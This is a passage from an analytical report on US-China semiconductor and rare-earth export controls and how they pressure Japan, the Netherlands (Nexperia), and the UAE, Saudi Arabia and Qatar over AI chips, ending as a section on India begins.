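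In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan still proposed more controls four months later, but it has no equivalent of the American ban on helping advanced Chinese factories. The warnings may be one reason, though lobbying by Japanese toolmakers would also explain the omission. The best evidence that the threat worked would be a draft from late 2024 with servicing limits that officials later removed, along with their reasons for removing them.

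### The rare-earth licences of 2025

China introduced export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Magnet shipments had collapsed by May, and Suzuki had to pause production of its Swift car in Japan. The American tariffs that provoked Beijing also targeted Japan, so Japan's loss can hardly have been a penalty for siding with Washington.

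In October China added five more elements, processing technology and battery materials to its controls, and for the first time covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The rules also called for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for logic chips of 14 nanometers or less, memory with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses. Had they taken full effect, they could have given Beijing a say over materials that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use, much as the foreign direct product rule gives Washington a say over their output.

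Beijing suspended the October expansion a month later under a deal with Washington. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The same day, it also extended its suspension of restrictions on 16 American organizations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes as carrying out an understanding reached in trade talks with the United States. Washington extended the suspension of its own rule on subsidiaries to January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Other countries had no part in this exchange, although their factories depend on it. Beijing never suspended the April licensing requirements, so it can still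 slow deliveries to any one country without writing a new rule.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), a letter to parliament from then economy minister Vincent Karremans, gives the official Dutch chronology. The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold the business to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, acquired a majority stake in 2019. Nexperia makes components in Europe, sends them to China for finishing and ships them back to European customers, according to DW. The Dutch and Chinese governments therefore each controlled territory that production depended on.

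In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Its subsidiary Nexperia was not listed, but American officials warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia could lose access to the American market. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes the minutes of a meeting: "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced." The CEO was Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. At the end of September, Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by listed ones.

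On September 30 Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia decisions that could harm the company's future in Europe, while production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Two days later the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, provisionally suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia directors. It then placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

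It is harder to say whether the Netherlands was siding with Washington. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, points out that the order came one day after it became clear that the American rule would cover the company. Karremans gives a different reason for the order, writing that the ministry learned on September 18 that Zhang was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign entity under his own control, and that plans to close or shrink European sites were well advanced. On September 25, before Washington published its rule, the ministry decided in principle to act.

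That chronology comes from a minister defending his decision, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal later found support for part of it. Its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* cites indications that Zhang changed strategy under threat of sanctions, without internal consultation. American pressure may therefore have produced the conduct that alarmed the Dutch, even if nobody in Washington asked for the order. Ministry papers from September 18 to 25 would show whether officials already knew when the American rule was coming and how much it influenced them.

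On October 4, Chinese officials told the Dutch that an export control aimed specifically at Nexperia was taking effect that day. Beijing blamed Dutch interference in a company's internal affairs and accused the United States of meddling in the legal proceedings, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to exempt some Nexperia chips from export ban* (2025).

The shortage soon reached car factories on other continents. Honda reduced output in the United States and Canada on October 27 and halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Halts Production at Mexico Plant amid Chip Shortage* (2025). Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) reports that the company then cut its forecast of annual operating profit from ¥700 billion to ¥550 billion. EVMagz, a trade site, puts the effect of the Nexperia shortage at ¥150 billion,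 equal to the whole cut, although weak demand in Asia also hurt Honda. Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply* reports that Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by finding another supplier, and that a Brazilian official warned that some Brazilian plants might stop within weeks. The Netherlands has a small car industry, so most of the damage fell on companies and countries that had made no decision about Nexperia.

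Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and a White House fact sheet on November 1 showed that the two governments had discussed Nexperia's deliveries. China exempted Nexperia chips for civilian use from its export curbs, and German and Japanese companies reported that chips were arriving again, according to The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10. Karremans suspended his own order on November 19, while a Dutch delegation was in Beijing. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act 19 November 2025* (2025), he called China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill." China's commerce ministry welcomed the suspension as a first step but said it did not address the root cause (MOFCOM, 2025).

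This is the clearest case of Chinese pressure changing a middle power's decision. But Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures remained in force. The Dutch government gave up an emergency power, although it needed that power less once an administrator held the shares. Nexperia must still tell the minister about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

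In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It said the minister's order had played no role in its decision. Wingtech said it regretted that the court had not restored its shareholder rights, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. The court there froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

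Nexperia responded by suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or risk penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech answered that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The Chinese owner has lost heavily from the dispute even though its own government took its side. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of the year.

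Beijing did not visibly extend the dispute to other Dutch trade. Karremans told parliament in December 2025 that the row remained limited to Nexperia (Kroet, 2025, *Nexperia row doesn't impact Dutch-Chinese trade relations, minister says*). An article on a Chinese-language website in Hungary did name six Dutch intelligence officers, which the newspaper de Volkskrant considered apparent retaliation by China, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. But the article mainly attacked Taiwan's military intelligence service, so its link to Nexperia is weak.

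### Japan after the Taiwan remarks

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Japanese parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan's forces to respond. On January 6, 2026, China banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to any Japanese buyer or project that would strengthen Japan's military. The ban also covers Chinese items that reach Japan through third countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Announces New Export Controls Targeting Japan* (2026).

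In February Beijing banned all dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organizations, including aerospace units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, according to The Nation's *China Bans Export of Dual-Use Goods to Japanese Firms* (2026). It put 20 others, including Subaru and the electronics maker TDK, on a watch list. Suppliers to those on the watch list must submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will serve no military purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities*. In June Beijing added 20 more organizations to the ban and another 20 to the watch list, China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reports.

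Trade fell more than the ban on military uses would suggest. China sold Japan no dysprosium or terbium in the first half of 2026, and shipments of some forms of tungsten, a metal used in car plants' cutting tools, also fell to zero, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Exports of some gallium products stopped for four months, while those of germanium and graphite hardly changed, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Exports of light rare earths continued. The Straits Times suggests that Beijing chose measures that would hurt Japan but were too narrow to provoke the United States.

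China says its export controls on Japan are meant to stop the country's "remilitarization" and its alleged attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Japan's record supports the view that Taiwan was the cause. Japan repeatedly tightened its chip-equipment controls from 2023 without losing its mineral supplies, but lost several of them within months of one statement about Taiwan. This comparison is imperfect because China did not require export licenses for heavy rare earths until April 2025, so it had fewer ready means of punishing Japan in 2023. However, it had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 without such a requirement.

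Chip policy could still have influenced which goods Beijing chose to restrict. Yttrium, for example, is used in semiconductor equipment, and exports of it to Japan had fallen to about 1 percent of the 2025 total. By October, Japanese officials and traders were warning that a shortage could disrupt car, defense and chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). If a settlement restored supplies after a concession on Taiwan and left Japan's equipment controls in place, chips were probably a side issue. A Chinese demand for looser equipment controls would suggest that chip policy mattered more.

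So far the measures have raised Japan's costs without changing its position. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Takaichi said that Japan's policy on Taiwan was unchanged, and she did not meet separately with Xi, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). Japanese companies have relied on stockpiles and scrap, which now provides about 70 percent of the material in Mitsubishi Materials' tungsten business. Tokyo also asked Washington to help persuade Beijing to relax the controls, so for now the pressure has made Japan more dependent on the United States.

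### States that China left alone

The United Arab Emirates gave Beijing a plausible reason to retaliate. From 2023 its leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to satisfy Washington. China did not publicly retaliate against the UAE, and trade between the two countries kept growing. Beijing may have judged the loss small, since Huawei and other Chinese companies still had a large business in the Emirates, which retaliation would have endangered. Private complaints or a quiet loss of contracts could have gone unnoticed, so the case shows only that China avoided open punishment.

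South Korea was more cautious. It did not publicly order Samsung and SK Hynix to avoid taking the customers Micron had lost in China, so Beijing had little to punish. But a shipbuilding case shows that China will sometimes punish companies simply for helping Washington. In October 2025 China barred Chinese companies from dealing with five American subsidiaries of South Korea's Hanwha Ocean because they had assisted a US investigation of Chinese shipping. The ban did not affect the rest of South Korea's trade, and China suspended it a month later as part of its truce with the United States.

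### American licences and Chinese materials

American pressure works mostly through permissions and tariffs. Washington typically announces a condition in advance and can reward a state or company that meets it, as with the exemption for American-owned buyers in the November 2026 chip rule. The foreign direct product rule also lets Washington act through exporters, so a company may stop a shipment before its own government has taken a position.

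China mostly applies pressure by restricting materials that foreign factories already use and by limiting access to its market, as when it excluded Micron from critical infrastructure. It also restricted tourism and seafood to pressure Japan. These measures usually come after the offending act. Officials can tighten them by slowing licensing without publishing a new rule, which makes them hard to challenge and easy to relax. Buyers' staff can also be at risk. In May 2026, Chinese authorities detained two Fuji Electric employees over an alleged attempt to take rare-earth products abroad.

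China's measures increasingly resemble American ones in legal form, with lists of foreign organizations and rules on goods that pass through third countries. But the American measures have changed more decisions, including Dutch equipment controls and the Korean companies' plans for their Chinese plants. One reason is that Washington usually asks for a new restriction, while Beijing tends to demand that a government reverse itself in public, which is politically harder. Substitutes also matter, since a toolmaker can recycle tungsten or draw on a stockpile, but a Korean memory plant cannot quickly replace its American machines.

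This comparison may understate China's influence, because plans that governments drop after a private warning don't appear in trade data. A better test would come if the Dutch government adopted the MATCH Act's limits on servicing. Chinese factories would then lose maintenance for machines they already own, which would give Beijing a direct grievance over chips. Beijing would also have its rare-earth licences in place, and new decrees under which it could punish ASML for obeying a foreign sanction.

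## Whether American chips buy exclusive loyalty: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Since 2023, the United States has used access to Nvidia chips to separate G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, from its Chinese suppliers. G42 removed Huawei equipment, gave up its Chinese investments, took an American executive onto its board and offered to let American officials see how it uses its chips. The rest of the country kept its Huawei phone networks and Chinese cloud companies, and continued to trade heavily with China. Saudi Arabia obtained a chip licence as large as G42's in 2025 with fewer known concessions. Qatar has joined the American coalition but has no known approval on that scale.

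### G42's break with China

G42 is closely tied to the Emirati state through its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company had worked with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, and American officials feared that China could gain access to advanced chips through its data centers. In October 2023 the United States extended its chip licence requirement to the UAE, so G42 needed American approval to buy advanced chips. A congressional advisory commission has since called AI partnerships between Chinese and Gulf companies a "new vector of vulnerability," according to Global Finance's *GCC's Balancing Act Amid US-China Tensions*.

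Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023. The timing, a month after the new licence rule, suggests that G42 was under pressure. TRENDS MENA attributes the switch from Huawei to American suppliers to American export rules.

Some of G42's Chinese investments stayed under Abu Dhabi ownership. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan report on the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, treats the transfer as an attempt to disguise G42's links to Beijing. A milder interpretation is that Washington mainly cared whether the company holding the chips had Chinese partners, a concern the transfer addressed while leaving Emirati money in China.

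In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft said it had worked closely with the American and Emirati governments on the deal, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud and accepted a binding agreement, backed by both governments, that let Microsoft audit G42's use of American technology.

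By breaking with China, G42 obtained licences for some Nvidia chips under these arrangements. But in January 2025 the Biden administration still put the UAE as a whole in the second tier of its Diffusion Rule, with a national cap.

### The campus agreement of May 2025

Two days after the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

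The chip quantities come from press reports. According to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of these a year, and most of the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the country.

In return, the White House said, the UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes one such exchange, in which G42 would build a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investors would invest in OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years.

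American operators reduced the risk of diversion, since a company such as Oracle or Microsoft has more to lose by angering the American government than the Emirati one. Their role also meant that the UAE gained less from the agreement than the headline number suggested, because it would supply land, electricity and capital for computers that mostly belonged to, or served, American companies.

The licenses then took months. In October 2025 Washington approved exports worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies in the UAE, and only after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives had traveled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask for chips. Semafor reports they had few security improvements left to offer because G42 already met industry standards. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested the Trump administration may have been short of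 staff time.

While it waited, G42 built computing capacity in the United States and worked with the American chip designers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. A buyer with a Chinese alternative might have threatened to switch, but Huawei had few chips to sell abroad, and asking for them would have endangered G42's pending licences. The delay is therefore good evidence for the dependence view.

On November 19, 2025, Washington authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The quantity was generous by the standard of the Diffusion Rule, whose basic cap for a whole Tier 2 country through 2027 equaled 13,192 GB300s:

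35,000 ÷ 13,192 ≈ 2.7.

It was modest beside the May agreement, at about a third of G42's reported share for a single year.

### How G42 proposes to let Washington watch its chips

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Guards and locks protect the buildings, which contain only Western-made hardware. The computers are physically separate from cameras and cooling systems that an intruder might use to reach them. The company screens customers and visitors and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. Semafor reports that sensors record how much computing power each customer uses, so a sudden increase could reveal someone training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

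In February 2026 G42 announced plans for an additional monitoring system that would continuously verify where each chip is, who physically controls it and whether its use is authorized. It would also use cryptography to track work at the level of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, told Congress that American policymakers would have "total transparency" over G42's clusters. He called the plan unprecedented and said it could spread to other members of the coalition, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026).

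Location checks are most useful against smuggling, because a chip that has left Abu Dhabi can no longer pass them. They are much less useful against remote access, because a Chinese company can rent computing power through a front company while the chips stay in place. The system would also need a way to identify whom each customer is really acting for. Usage records can help, but only if someone outside G42 examines them.

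The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 would help define the standards that decide its own access to chips. Their objection is convincing if American officials see only what G42 chooses to report, but weaker if the chips themselves produce records that the company can't alter, which is presumably the purpose of the cryptography. G42 announced an intention and gave no completion date, so neither side has results to cite yet.

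Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to Emirati concern about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad. G42 first wanted to keep foreign governments away from its customers' data, but it now offers one of them a permanent view of its data centers.

### The easing of July 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. After the war began, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly about chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Next Web cites. On July 10 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that receive favorable treatment, including India, South Korea and many European states. The official text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), mentions the country's "key role advancing U.S. interests"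 in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) presents the chips as a reward for Emirati help in the war.

After the change in status, Washington kept its licence requirement for AI chip sales to the UAE and exempted only named buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods, such as military items and satellites | Expiry |
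|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No licence needed | Simplified access | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Simplified access | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | No simplified access | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, with favorable review | No simplified access | None |
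| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless Washington approves them | None unless Washington approves them | None |

American companies thus received broader and more lasting permission than the Emirati company that had made the concessions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions that headlines about broad new access may overstate the practical benefit to some companies in the UAE. A Chinese company's branch in Dubai gains nothing, because Washington requires a licence for AI chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. American officials confirmed this in May 2026, according to Mondaq.

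The approval process is also unusually political. A company applies to the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. An administration can use this process to reward a friendly government quickly, but a later administration can refuse the same government just as fast.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. The rule does not define the phrase. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that a new company based in the United States was another option. G42 declined to comment. The Next Web argues that each of G42's concessions has brought only temporary permission. Becoming a U.S. company would be a much larger concession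 than removing a supplier, because the UAE would have to give up legal control of its best-known AI company, or at least move it under American law.

### Whether money explains the approvals

Washington may have favoured the UAE for reasons other than loyalty. Four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business founded by Trump and his sons, in a deal worth half a billion dollars. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including the campus agreement and G42's licence, and say these decisions raise the possibility of "pay to play."

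Helberg rejected this suggestion at the February hearing, saying it assumed that the UAE had obtained something it would otherwise have been denied, whereas the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. Humain also received an equally large licence on the same day, which the World Liberty purchase cannot explain by itself. Even so, the purchase makes it harder to know which favor or concession Washington was rewarding, and so harder for another government to learn from the Emirati example.

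### Promised chips and finished buildings

| | Promised or reported in 2025 | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the UAE | 500,000 a year until 2027 | No published total of deliveries |
| Chips for G42 | 100,000 a year | 35,000 licensed in November 2025; purchases without a licence allowed since July 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts, with the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished and entering testing |
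| Chips for Humain | Several hundred thousand over several years | 35,000 licensed in November 2025; first shipment received in December 2025 |

The buildings have been as much of a limit as the licences. A GB300 draws roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the surrounding server equipment. A full year's quota for the UAE would therefore need

500,000 × 2 kilowatts = 1,000,000 kilowatts, or 1 gigawatt.

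After a year and a half, the campus has finished buildings for a fifth of that. Even if Washington had approved every chip in the agreement, the site would have had no room for most of them. G42's 35,000 licensed chips would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the new buildings' capacity.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). On December 8, 2026, the developer announced that the two buildings were complete, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were only entering commissioning, the testing of power, cooling and equipment before regular use. A delay of a few months is short for a project of this size, especially in a country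 that was under missile attack that year.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, had projected that the two buildings would provide the computing power of 253,000 H100s and cost $7.6 billion. That would make Abu Dhabi a major site by standards outside the United States and China. The same developer was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate, more than a year behind schedule.

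### Humain's chips

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, during the Gulf tour on which President Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The company planned 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, and Nvidia agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s, according to The Decoder. Humain then spread its orders among American suppliers. Fortune (2025) lists a $10 billion agreement with AMD for 500 megawatts of computing, an agreement with Qualcomm for another 200 megawatts, and a partnership with the chip start-up Groq.

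The November licence covered 35,000 Nvidia chips, almost twice the first planned batch. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reported that the first shipment arrived at the end of December 2025, seven months after the original announcement. Humain had planned to open data centers in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). All the licensed chips together would use about 70 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the company's goal for 2030.

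As a new company, Humain could buy American equipment from the start, whereas G42 had to remove its Huawei equipment. Saudi officials had also signaled early that they would choose the United States over China if they had to. In 2024 the head of Alat, a state-backed electronics manufacturer, said the company would drop its Chinese partnerships if the United States objected to them.

Washington's published conditions applied to Humain, the company that would hold the chips, rather than to Saudi Arabia as a whole. When Humain received its licence, the kingdom had agreements with China on transferring defense technology, and the oil company Aramco was openly using models from China's DeepSeek. The licence suggests that a Gulf buyer could get the same terms as G42 without first making a costly break with Chinese suppliers, provided that its own data centers were free of Chinese equipment. Soliman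 (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, places both licences within a wider American "Compute Diplomacy," which also helps explain why Washington treated the two rivals equally.

### Qatar's smaller place

Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East and joined Pax Silica in early 2026. Its state-backed telecommunications company, Ooredoo, agreed in 2024 to install Nvidia chips in its data centers. In December 2025 a new national AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield. But the US government does not appear to have announced a bulk chip licence for a Qatari company like those for G42 and Humain, or a list of exempt buyers like the Emirati one.

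Qatar may have asked for fewer chips, since it started later and had smaller plans. Its case still suggests that an alliance with the United States and a large investment budget don't guarantee a special arrangement. The UAE had both, but it had also negotiated for years over one company's conduct, and American officials wanted to acknowledge its role in the war in 2026.

### What each state kept with China

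| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and cloud | Huawei equipment in mobile networks; a second Alibaba data center in Dubai since October 2025 | A Huawei cloud region in Riyadh since 2023; Alibaba's cloud venture with the national telecom company | Huawei equipment in mobile networks |
| Trade | About $100 billion in 2024 | More than $100 billion in 2024 | Gas supply contracts of up to 27 years |
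| Investment | G42's former China fund, under Lunate | A Lenovo computer factory with Saudi state backing | Chinese state companies' stakes in gas expansion |
| Forums | Joined BRICS in 2024; dialogue partner of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Invited to BRICS but never clearly confirmed as a member; dialogue partner of the Shanghai body | Dialogue partner of the Shanghai body |

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a security body that China helped found. Neither asks its members or partners to give up American technology, so the Gulf states lost little by joining them.

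Gulf trade with China is harder to replace. *Before the Current Middle East Tensions*, from the National University of Singapore's Middle East Institute, describes a relationship that once consisted mostly of oil and gas and now includes Chinese solar and other clean-energy equipment. Gulf governments want that equipment partly to power the data centers where they install American chips.

The dispute over Huawei's phone networks is the best test of how much Washington could get the UAE to concede. In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 50 American F-35 fighter jets. American officials worried that Huawei's 5G equipment could let China collect information about the aircraft, and they wanted the company removed from the country's networks. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, limits on its sovereignty and the balance of costs and benefits. Huawei was one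 of several disputes, but the UAE gave up a weapon it had wanted for years when the American terms extended to its national infrastructure. This was hedging by the strict definition, because the UAE accepted a loss to keep its freedom of action.

Two years later the UAE accepted similar terms for G42. Applying them to one company was a much smaller concession than applying them to a national phone network, and Huawei had no comparable AI chips to offer instead.

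None of the three has looked to China for protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the Gulf monarchies still buy mainly American weapons, turn to Europe when they diversify, and buy Chinese arms mostly when Washington has refused a sale. They can hedge in ways that disappoint American officials, such as over a cloud company or a summit, but they have no substitute for American air defenses, which the war with Iran made more important.

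### The war and the case for building in the Gulf

In early March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one of its sites in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted banks and other businesses that relied on Amazon's cloud. Iran later named the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi as a target.

By September the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country now intended to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. Construction of the first two buildings continued.

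Splitting the campus limits what one missile can destroy, but it would probably make the largest new models harder to train. The chips that train a large model exchange data constantly and work best close together on very fast connections. Running existing models to answer users' questions requires far less coordination between machines, so it suits scattered sites better. Each site also needs its own power connection, cooling and protection, so the UAE would lose some of the savings that made one enormous campus attractive.

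Before the war, the Gulf's appeal to investors rested on cheap energy, plentiful capital, quick building permits and a position between Europe, Africa and Asia. The energy and capital remain, but investors now also have to consider damage, insurance and the chance that war will disrupt service to customers who have no part in it. The danger had not passed by November 17, when the UAE condemned a renewed Iranian attack on Bahrain, according to a notice on the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

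The war thus made chips easier for the UAE to obtain and riskier to install there. American companies no longer need licenses to send chips to their Emirati data centers, so the number they send will indicate how they judge that risk. Officials in Washington once feared that chips in Abu Dhabi might end up serving China. They must now also consider whether a large share of American computing power should be within range of Iranian missiles.

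### Exclusive companies, unaligned economies

American officials can reasonably argue that they obtained exclusivity where it matters most. The largest chip orders in the UAE go to American companies or to G42, which has removed its Chinese equipment, excludes Chinese nationals from its sites and has offered to let Washington monitor how it uses the chips. A Huawei phone mast in Dubai does not give anyone access to an Nvidia cluster in Abu Dhabi. Helberg also said that the Emirati government, not only G42, had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns about China. He did not list them, so the UAE may have given up more than is publicly known.

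But the State Department wants more than secure data centers. It also wants partners that do not support a competing Chinese vision of AI. Gulf governments have not met that standard, since they welcome Chinese cloud companies, and some Emirati and Saudi products run on Chinese models. Washington licensed chip exports to them anyway. This supports the layered view, because the Gulf states kept American and Chinese suppliers in separate companies and buildings instead of choosing one power for the whole economy.

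The bargain looks less favorable to the Gulf now than it did in November 2025, when it could be seen as advanced chips in return for one company's change of suppliers. Even then, the UAE had already promised matching investments. It has since accepted an American role in monitoring and supported an American war, yet G42's permission lasts less than nine months. Known deliveries are far smaller than the announced quotas, and American companies control most of what the UAE was to receive. But the UAE is hosting one of the largest AI sites outside the United States and China, which it could not have equipped with Chinese hardware.

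The leverage view also has some support here. The UAE could offer money, energy and military cooperation, and Washington changed its rules after receiving them. Yet the UAE nearly always made its concession first, then waited for American officials to decide what it would get in return. The officials could make it wait because the chips had no good substitute, and few of the many ways the UAE could use its capital would bring it computing power.

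The outcome on April 6, 2027, will show more clearly how much leverage each side has. If G42 sells a majority stake to keep its access, Washington will have used a condition about the company's suppliers to bring the company itself under American control. If Washington renews the permission without a sale, it will have valued Emirati money and support against Iran more than American ownership of G42.

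## Whether a large state can take American technology and stay uncommitted: India

India has bought American chips, attracted large American data-center investments and joined Pax Silica without giving up any Chinese technology that it wanted to keep. It had restricted Chinese apps, investors and telecoms suppliers since 2020 for reasons of its own, including a border dispute with China, so Washington had little left to ask for. As far as is known, no Indian company has had to remove equipment or let American officials see into its data centers, as G42 did. India's concessions to Washington in 2026 were mostly over tariffs and Russian oil, and the two governments had not signed the trade agreement by mid-November.

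### What India offers and what it lacks

India has 1.4 billion people, and OpenAI counts it as its largest market after the United States. By a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, many of them for American companies. India also has land for data centers, and its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centers.

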